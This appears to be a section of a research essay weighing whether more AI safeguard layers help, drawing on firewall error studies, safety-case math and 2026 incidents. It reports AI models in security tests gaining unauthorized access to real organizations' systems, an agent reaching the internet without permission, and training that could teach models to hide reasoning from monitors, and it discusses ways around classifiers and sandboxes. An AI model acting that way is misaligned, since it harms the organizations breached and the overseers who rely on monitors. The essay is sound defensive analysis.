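Every layer has settings that people must choose correctly and keep up to date. If a bigger stack leads operators to make more mistakes, some of those mistakes may switch off the protection that the extra layers were meant to add. Perrow and Sagan based their warnings about added safeguards mostly on accidents, but computer security also has counts of ordinary mistakes. The best counts come from firewalls, which use a list of rules to control traffic between networks.

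### Errors in company firewalls

In *A Quantitative Study of Firewall Configuration Errors*, Wool (2004) examined 37 sets of firewall rules from companies, laboratories and universities, all written for Check Point's FireWall-1. Wool looked for 12 kinds of error, such as letting any type of traffic in from outside or letting administrators log in over an unencrypted connection. Nine of the 12 appeared in more than half of the firewalls.

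Wool measured the complexity of each rule set with a simple sum:

complexity = rules + objects + i(i − 1)/2

The objects are the computers and groups of computers that administrators have defined for use in the rules, and i is the number of network connections on the firewall. The last term counts the pairs of connections that traffic can pass between, just as seven layers form 21 pairs. Complexity scores ranged from 30 to 8,521, and a rule set had about ln(complexity) + 1.5 errors. Every firewall with three errors or fewer scored below 100, but so did two with at least six errors.

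Wool (2010), in *Trends in Firewall Configuration Errors*, repeated the work on 84 rule sets from Check Point and Cisco firewalls, this time looking for 36 kinds of error. The new complexity score could be used for both makers' firewalls and gave more weight to the number of network connections. The number of errors again rose with complexity, following about 8 × log₁₀(complexity) − 10.

| Complexity score | Errors predicted in 2004 (of 12) | Errors predicted in 2010 (of 36) |
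|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.1 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 8.4 | 14 |
| 5,000 | 10.0 | 20 |

The two studies scored complexity differently, so the columns show a rise within each study and not a change between them.

Both samples are small. They came from organizations willing to pay for an audit or for auditing software, and these organizations may have had worse firewalls than most. Wool also cofounded a company that sells such software. These biases probably affect the total number of errors more than the link between errors and complexity.

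The cause of that link is less certain. In a post to a firewall mailing list, Wool (2006) explained it by saying that people "just can't wrap our heads around the complexity of big firewall configs". But larger rule sets could have more errors even if nobody found them confusing, because they have more places for an error to occur. If every rule has a 1% chance of containing a particular error, a set of 10 rules has about a 10% chance of containing it somewhere, and a set of 100 has about a 63% chance. Age may matter too, since an old firewall can accumulate both rules and mistakes without one causing the other. Firewalls running on Sun computers tended to have more errors, and Wool suspected that they had longer histories and more administrators as well as more complex rules.

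Wool recommends giving a new part of the network its own small firewall instead of adding rules to the main one. This should reduce mistakes if large rule sets confuse people. But if every rule is equally likely to be wrong, splitting 200 rules between two firewalls leaves the expected number of bad rules unchanged, although each bad rule may expose less of the network. Neither study compared organizations that had split their firewalls with ones that hadn't.

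These studies are also hard to use as an argument against layering, because following Wool's advice means running more firewalls. The studies measured the complexity of settings inside one device, not the number of protections in a system. They are good evidence for giving each layer few settings, but seven simple layers might be easier to run than a single classifier with hundreds of exemptions.

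### What staff must keep right in an AI stack

An AI stack has many settings of this kind. Anthropic can run several classifiers at once, each watching for a different type of harm, and it regularly updates them as usage changes. A 2025 safeguards plan from Anthropic adds more powerful classifiers that look for jailbreaks offline, and lets some users access models without the usual output restrictions. For each area, the table gives an invented example of a mistake staff could overlook.

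| Area | Possible mistake |
|---|---|
| Thresholds | Someone loosens a filter after complaints, and nobody retests the stack |
| Versions | A probe trained on the old model keeps running on the new one |
| Routing | A cascade stops passing one type of suspicious conversation to its second classifier |
| Exemptions | A vetted user changes jobs but keeps the special access |
| Logging | A filter blocks requests but leaves no record for the account review |
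| Coverage | A new product launches without a monitor that the older products have |

If seven layers each need attention in all six areas, a developer with five products has 210 things to keep right. If staff get each one right 99.9% of the time, there is a 19% chance that at least one is wrong. With a single layer, the chance would be 3%.

But more mistakes don't necessarily mean more harm. If someone forgets to switch on a veto layer, the other layers still stop as much as they would if that layer didn't exist. The mistake does harm if the developer has relaxed other protections because it relies on the missing layer, or if the same mistake disables several layers at once.

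Changing the protected model can make a layer useless even if the layer itself stays the same. For example, a toy probe might read two activations, a₁ and a₂, and flag a conversation when 1 × a₁ + 0 × a₂ is above 2. In the old model, a conversation about dangerous biology produces a₁ = 3 and a₂ = 0, so it scores 3 and the probe flags it. Further training might change how the model represents the subject, so that the same conversation produces a₁ = 0 and a₂ = 3 and scores 0. The probe would still run without an error, and people could mistake the drop in flags for a drop in misuse. A new model with a different number of activations would be safer in this respect, because the software would probably crash and someone would investigate.

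A classifier that reads text can also become less accurate if the new model words its answers differently from the examples the classifier learned from. A developer that always uses the latest version of a judge could also end up with a weaker layer, as the two versions of Sonnet in Yang's study showed. Running a fixed set of known harmful examples through every layer after each change would reveal most of these failures, but it adds maintenance work.

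### Alert overload

Reporting layers create daily work because someone has to read the alerts. In 1999 the computer scientist Stefan Axelsson pointed out that when attacks are rare, even an accurate intrusion detector will produce far more false alarms than real ones.

The same problem can make an extra monitor harmful. For example, a monitor might check a million agent actions a day, 10 of them harmful. It flags 9 of the harmful actions and 0.1% of the harmless ones, so staff receive about 1,000 false alerts along with 9 real ones. If they can read about 1,000 alerts a day, they will find nearly all 9. The developer then adds a second monitor of the same quality whose errors are unrelated to the first one's. Together the monitors flag almost all 10 harmful actions, but they produce about 2,000 false alerts. Staff can now read only about half the alerts, and if they pick them at random, they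 will find only about 5 harmful actions.

Staff could instead start with the few actions that both monitors flagged and spend the remaining time on the others. They would then find about 9, the same as with one monitor. Unlike a veto layer, an added reporting layer can let more harm through, because it takes up staff time needed to review the other layers' reports.

AI developers have described strained reviewers but have not measured how the number of alerts affects review quality. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), by the spring of 2026 the company was producing training environments (the tasks and tools a model practices with) faster than its systems could vet them. A person had to judge each environment that the automated monitors flagged. Reviewers sometimes dismissed these flags as false positives, and flawed environments stayed in training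 longer than they should have. The reviewers may have been overloaded, or the cases may have been hard to judge.

OpenAI's staff also had warnings before its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, and that the on-call staff investigated and decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in late May another team had seen an agent reach the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not recognize the wider problem. Staff misjudged a few important signals or failed to pass them on, which another monitor would not have fixed. Neither account suggests that they had too many alerts to read.

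### A setting that switched off two layers

The clearest documented case of a wrong setting in an AI stack lasted eleven months. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that, between May 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers did not block anything on the platforms where outside contractors talk to its models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people generated some 133 million exchanges on these platforms during that time. The cause was a flag, a marker attached to traffic, that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. The flag also switched off logging, so the reviewers who might have noticed the problem received nothing from these platforms.

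Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent during the period. It marked 1,197 conversations as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. Of the other 440, 378 came from people whose job was to test the model with dangerous requests. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the test conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, but says that finding it points to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues". An earlier risk report, published in February while the gap was open, did not cover these platforms.

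Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review of the company's disclosures, was troubled by how long such mistakes last and how much traffic they affect. Zvi adds that someone who claims to have got around the classifiers may have found a route that avoids them rather than a jailbreak that fools them. Tests that attack only the classifiers would miss such a route.

This case supports the worry about upkeep, but fewer layers would not have prevented it, because a stack with one classifier could have had the same exemption. The mistake lasted so long because one flag controlled both the blocking and the logging of what needed blocking. If logging had been controlled separately, Anthropic could have found the gap much earlier.

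### Tests with safeguards deliberately off

The break-ins during cybersecurity tests in 2026 had a different cause. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which the company left out its usual classifiers and monitoring to measure what the models themselves could do. This was safe only if the test environment was sealed. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, the environment had internet access, and in six runs Claude gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations.

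Neither company knew about the open connection. Anthropic began a review of 141,006 runs on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident, and had identified all three cases by the next day. The earliest case dated from April. The two affected organizations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything either.

The configuration error mattered so much here because there were almost no other safeguards. Anthropic concluded that it "had been largely relying on a single layer of defense". It said there should also have been explicit limits in the prompt, a check that the environment was sealed, and monitoring that could intervene during a run. It also believes that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what Claude did.

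OpenAI's tests lacked layers too. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, quotes the company's statement that its safeguards were "intentionally not enabled". OpenAI already used monitors to read models' reasoning during much of its training and internal coding work, but not during these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, since OpenAI improved the monitors during its investigation, with the benefit of hindsight. In a separate test, OpenAI found that the software and instructions it uses in ChatGPT could make its models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure.

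One way to sort such incidents is to ask whether one layer fewer or one layer more would have helped. In both companies' tests, removing a layer would not have helped, but adding a working one probably would have. These are failures of missing layers, so they are not evidence that large stacks are hard to run. However, developers turn safeguards off for tests like these because the safeguards interfere with measuring the model, so each added layer may increase complexity by requiring another exemption that someone has to manage. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters that models inside the labs often run without such safeguards, according to Gioino.

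A fault in Anthropic's training system is closer to what Wool found in firewalls. In a fraction of training runs, Anthropic had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, which could teach a model to hide its real reasoning and so weaken any monitor that reads it. The company traced this to several wrong settings, and found other problems caused by "messy code accumulating over time". In April 2026 it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and rebuilt the system around an agreed specification. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments for various problems and restored them only after someone had fixed them. Simplifying the system was the right remedy here, but the complexity was in the training software, not in the number of safeguards.

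None of these cases shows how common such mistakes are. A company that searches its records and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that does neither.

### Safe defaults and central control

Better tools can take over some of the upkeep. Check Point changed its default settings in version 4.1 of its firewall and added a setup guide, which together could have prevented five of the 12 errors in the 2004 study. The average number of errors was 9.63 in the older versions and 7.17 in the newer ones, a drop about half as large as hoped. Wool suggests that firewalls upgraded from an older version probably kept their old settings. In Wool's second study, newer versions were no better, because all 36 errors came from rules that administrators wrote themselves. A safe default therefore helps only with the choices it covers, and it may not apply to systems already running.

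AI developers are now adopting similar measures. Anthropic wants cybersecurity evaluations to run without internet access by default, and wants someone to verify the configuration before each one. It has built a classifier that ends a task and alerts a person if a model unexpectedly gets online, and it is working on controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. According to Zvi, it also plans to gather the logs of all critical AI development in one place and have AI search them for problems. OpenAI has connected its monitors to automatic alerts and hopes eventually to shut down severe cases without waiting for a person.

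Central control makes mistakes rarer but can make each one worse. Suppose seven layers each have their own switch, and each switch has an independent 2% chance of being wrong at some point in a year. The chance that at least one is wrong is 13%, but the chance that all seven are wrong is negligible. Replacing them with one well-guarded central switch might cut the chance of any mistake to 0.5%, but a mistake there would turn off the whole stack.

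A developer can keep most of the benefit of a central system by using a separate one to detect mistakes. For example, a separate program could send known harmful requests through every product each day and raise an alarm if one gets an answer. If that program had its own 0.5% yearly chance of failing, independently of the central switch, both would fail in about one year in 40,000. This figure holds only if no single error can disable both, and in Anthropic's case one flag disabled both the blocking and the logging.

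## Do more layers make safety easier or harder to demonstrate?

A stack can be safer than its developer can show. If a developer adds a veto layer and never tests it, the stack may be safer, but the developer has no new evidence to offer a regulator. If the developer instead tidies up its routing code, the miss rate might not change, but a reviewer could much more easily confirm that every request reaches the filters.

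A safety case must be "compelling" and "comprehensible" as well as valid, under the UK Ministry of Defence definition that *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses. The simplest AI safety case shows that the model lacks the ability to do the harm, so it needs no layers of safeguards. Once a model has that ability, the case has to rely on safeguards, and each one gives the reviewer more to check.

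### One strong filter or three moderate ones

Suppose a developer wants to show that its safeguards let through at most 1% of harmful requests. With one strong filter, it could test 299 harmful requests and find that the filter catches them all. If the true miss rate were above 1%, the chance of catching all 299 would be less than 5%. The argument also needs four other claims to hold: the test requests resemble real ones, the test software recorded the results correctly, every real request reaches the filter, and the filter in the product is still the one the developer tested.

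Now suppose the developer tests three moderately effective filters separately, and each misses 30 of 300 requests, or 10%. Multiplying the three rates gives 0.1%, a tenth of the target, but that figure depends on more claims.

| Extra claim | How it could be false | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Independence: the other two filters together catch at least 90% of what the first misses | All three fail to read the same cipher | Results from all three on the same requests |
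| Order: each filter receives the same text in the product as in its test | A new layer rewrites requests before they reach the filters | A check that every layer only blocks |
| Coverage: every request reaches all three filters | One product skips a filter | Regular test requests sent through each product |
| Upkeep: all three filters are still as tested | Someone loosens a threshold after complaints | A new test after each change |

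The claims about coverage and upkeep now have to hold for three filters instead of one. When these are counted separately for each filter, the list of supporting claims grows from four to ten. If a reviewer has 2% doubt about each claim, the total doubt from these claims is at most 8% for the single filter and 20% for the three.

These totals are upper limits because doubts can overlap and one false claim doesn't necessarily make the conclusion false. For example, with one of the three filters switched off, the other two would still let through only 1% if they missed independently. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) presents a more systematic way to calculate confidence from how an argument divides its claims. Even so, the three filters could easily have the lower miss rate and leave the reviewer less sure that the product meets its target.

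### Two lines of argument for one system

Developers can also support a claim with two separate arguments, which engineers call legs. The number of legs doesn't depend on the number of layers. A claim about one filter can have two legs, such as a test and a mathematical proof, while a claim about a stack of three filters has only one if the developer's only evidence is a single test of the stack.

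Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, studied how much a second leg helps. They considered a program that must fail less than once in 1,000 uses. The testing leg is a long run of tests without a failure. The verification leg is a successful check, by logical reasoning, that the program matches its specification. Testing depends on a correct oracle, which decides whether each output is right, and verification depends on a correct specification. If the engineers misunderstood what the program should do, they may have got both wrong.

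Littlewood and Wright defined confidence as the probability that an expert gives the claim, and doubt as the remainder. The expert starts with opinions about the program, the specification and the oracle, then updates them by the rules of probability when the evidence arrives. If the program's true failure rate is s, the chance that it passes n tests is:

(1 − s)ⁿ if the oracle is right, and 1 if the oracle is wrong

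The second part is deliberately pessimistic because it assumes that a wrong oracle never detects a failure. Similarly, any program passes verification against a wrong specification, while a faulty program rarely passes against a correct one.

A second leg usually helps because an unreliable program is unlikely to pass both checks unless the weak points of both fail together. In the most favorable example, the expert's doubt is about 12% after either 4,602 clean tests or verification alone, and 4.5% after both.

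That example is more favorable than it looks. In its figures, a wrong oracle is less likely when the specification is wrong, even though the paper's text describes the link as positive. The table shows the results of the paper's formula when only this link changes.

| Chance of a wrong oracle if the specification is right | Chance if it is wrong | Doubt after testing | Doubt after verification | Doubt after both |
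|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62% (published example) | 29% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 4.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 12.6% | 12.0% | 6.9% |
| 38% | 71% | 12.9% | 12.0% | 9.1% |

The last row is the most realistic, because people who misunderstand a task tend to get both the specification and the tests wrong. In that row, the second leg removes only about a quarter of the doubt. Multiplying the two separate doubts would give about 1.5% in every row, which is far too low. The expert begins with about 20% doubt and each leg alone removes less than half of it, so the two together cannot remove nearly all of it.

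Littlewood and Wright also found a case in which good news lowers confidence.

| Evidence | Confidence in the program | Chance that the specification is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 0.03% |
| Successful verification | 96.6% | 3.9% |
| 10,006 clean tests | 99.96% | 0.04% |
| Both | 96.7% | 3.7% |

Clean tests and successful verification each raise confidence on their own, but successful verification after 10,006 clean tests raises doubt from 0.04% to 3.3%. The expert thinks that fewer than 1% of programs are free of faults, and that a program with faults almost never passes verification against a correct specification. A pass is therefore more than 100 times as likely with a wrong specification as with a correct one. The expert also believes that a wrong specification almost always comes with a wrong test oracle, which would make the clean tests worthless. Without tests, verification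 still lowers doubt overall because there is a lot of doubt to remove. After the clean tests there is hardly any left, so a pass adds more doubt about the specification than it removes about the program.

They found this example by numerical search and admit that some of its assumptions look unrealistic, such as the expert's near certainty at the start that the specification is right. They take no position on whether real experts would reason this way. They could not find the opposite case, in which clean tests lower the confidence that verification had produced.

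A similar inference can be reasonable for AI safeguards. If a filter that everyone thought was mediocre catches all 10,000 test attacks, a careful reviewer might suspect that the test software counts crashes as catches. The reviewer would then have to distrust every earlier result from that software. Adding a veto layer can't make a stack miss more of the same requests, but impressive test results for that layer can make a reviewer less confident in the stack.

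### A worked safety case for misuse

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a full argument that a hypothetical AI assistant does not raise the expected harm from one type of misuse above a set threshold. The assistant's safeguards are trained refusals, input and output classifiers, identity checks, account bans, payments for reported jailbreaks, and daily updates that patch known jailbreaks. The case covers novices with less than $30,000 to spend.

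The argument measures the attacker's time instead of a miss rate. Paid testers try to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long each answer takes them. A model then converts this delay into risk:

chance of success after (t + E) days with safeguards = chance of success after t days without them

E is the extra time the attacker spends getting past the safeguards. For example, a novice with an unguarded assistant might have a 10% chance of success after 20 days. If the safeguards add 40 days, the novice reaches that 10% only on day 60, and many people would have given up by then. The developer estimates how long novices would persist, how many would try each year and how much damage a success would do. The developer then subtracts the risk that would exist without any assistant to find how much the assistant contributes.

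The main test covers the assembled stack except for account bans. Frequent bans would leave testers little time to look for jailbreaks, so instead of banning them, the developer tells them when they would have lost an account and adds time to their score. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. If that takes three days and a tester would have lost five accounts, the developer adds 15 days.

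Testers attack the refusals and classifiers together, so the argument doesn't depend on those layers failing independently. The estimate of how much time bans add is weaker, because it assumes that each ban delays an attacker by the same amount. An attacker who finds a seller of ready-made accounts might spend three days on the first replacement and a few minutes on each of the rest. Clymer and colleagues do ask experts to adjust for illegal methods that the testers can't try.

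Coverage and upkeep are still separate claims, and there is little evidence for either. The argument that the safeguards will stay in place relies on the developer's own procedures and on the lack of any outsider likely to remove the safeguards. But an internal setting caused the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's biology filters, so the absence of hostile outsiders would not have prevented it.

The case also depends on the developer fixing any rising risk within one month, as it promises to do. In a simulation with example settings, risk passed the threshold three months after a jailbreak that defeated every safeguard became available. A month would be too slow for a harm that someone could cause in a few days. Clymer and colleagues say the argument is difficult to make for such harms. They also call their risk calculation "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters".

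### Official guidance and OpenAI's rules for training

The UK government's AI Security Institute, which helped write that example, also advises developers on how to evaluate safeguards. Its *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps. The developer states what the safeguards must achieve, lists the safeguards, gathers evidence, plans regular reassessment, and then decides whether all this justifies the claim that the safeguards are good enough. The list should include maintenance safeguards, which keep the others effective over time. The guidance also recommends that outside parties gather or review the evidence.

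The guidance accepts attacks on "either all safeguards combined or individual components", so a developer could follow it without ever attacking the complete system. A practical reason, according to the AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, is that testing everything at once is often difficult. But a developer that tests only the parts still has to justify how it combines the results. The stack that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested refused far more harmless requests than expected from the results for its parts, and Yang's study found that a layer's accuracy alone is a poor guide to what it adds to other layers.

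OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines apply to training, when the main danger is the model itself and not a malicious user. OpenAI wants structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. According to 卜's Chinese news report, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the documents must cover alignment training, the sandbox and live monitoring. Another team member then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, which the training team must answer. Any of the senior leaders who review the case can veto the run.

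The report describes tests of OpenAI's safeguards that mostly cover one part at a time. OpenAI wants testers to attack the sandbox continuously, and wants monitors that reliably catch known kinds of misbehavior. During alignment training, staff should track whether the model recognizes tests and changes its behavior. The report mentions no exercise in which a model tries to get past all three protections in one attempt. Such a test would be valuable because every layer guards against the same model, and a capable model might use the same skill to behave well in training, find a hole in the sandbox and hide its actions from the monitor.

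The guidelines are stronger on maintaining the safety case. If staff don't respond to a priority alert in time, training pauses automatically. OpenAI also wants auditors to have enough access to check the claims, and it wants a plan for pausing every affected run if someone finds a flaw that undermines the safety case. A reviewer could still approve a case because each part looks sound on its own, but the approval would lapse once someone showed the case to be wrong.

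### Testing the whole stack

Attacking the whole stack at once is the most direct way to avoid relying on claims about independence and order. In the earlier example, the developer could run 299 harmful requests through all three filters together. If none got through, the result would support the 1% target as well as the single filter's test did, even if the filters tend to miss the same requests. A reviewer would not need to understand how the layers interact to assess the result.

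Showing with the same confidence that the miss rate is no higher than 0.1% would take 2,995 harmful requests without a miss. The result applies only to the stack as tested. A developer that changes each of seven layers once a month needs 84 retests a year. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' example updates its model and classifiers every day, which is one reason the testers keep attacking after launch.

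A good result also doesn't guarantee that the safeguards will stop a different attacker, and testing the whole stack doesn't show which layers stopped the attacks. If one filter caught everything, the developer might believe it had three protections when it had only one. Repeating the test with each layer switched off in turn would expose this, but would require one more test per layer.

### Resting the claim on one small layer

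A developer can also base the main claim on a single layer that is simple enough to inspect, and leave the others out of the argument. This is close to OscarD's preference for one clear argument over many vaguer ones, except that the other layers keep running.

Suppose an agent pays a company's invoices through a payment service that refuses any transfer that would bring the day's total above $1,000. An engineer can read that rule, check that the agent has no other way to move money, and conclude that the agent cannot pay out more than $1,000 a day. The conclusion holds even if a jailbreak defeats the model's training and every monitor. The developer can also retune or replace those layers without having to demonstrate the limit again, provided the layers cannot change or bypass it. Littlewood and Wright mention an existing scheme that similarly pairs a potentially complex line of argument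 with a deliberately simple one.

However, the claim covers only what the rule covers. The agent could still lose $1,000 every day or send the company's bank details to a stranger. The small layer may also depend on larger systems that are harder to inspect, as OpenAI's isolated test environment depended on its software-package service.

For harmful answers, where no short rule is good enough, the developer could base its safety argument on its best classifier and leave out the other layers. The argument would then need no claims about independence and order, but it could make a safe product look unsafe. Suppose the target is to miss no more than 1% of harmful answers, and the classifier alone misses 3% while the whole stack misses 0.5%. The simple argument fails although the product meets its target. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly cautious evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening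 companies for no reason. To show that the product meets its target, the developer would have to go back to testing the whole stack.
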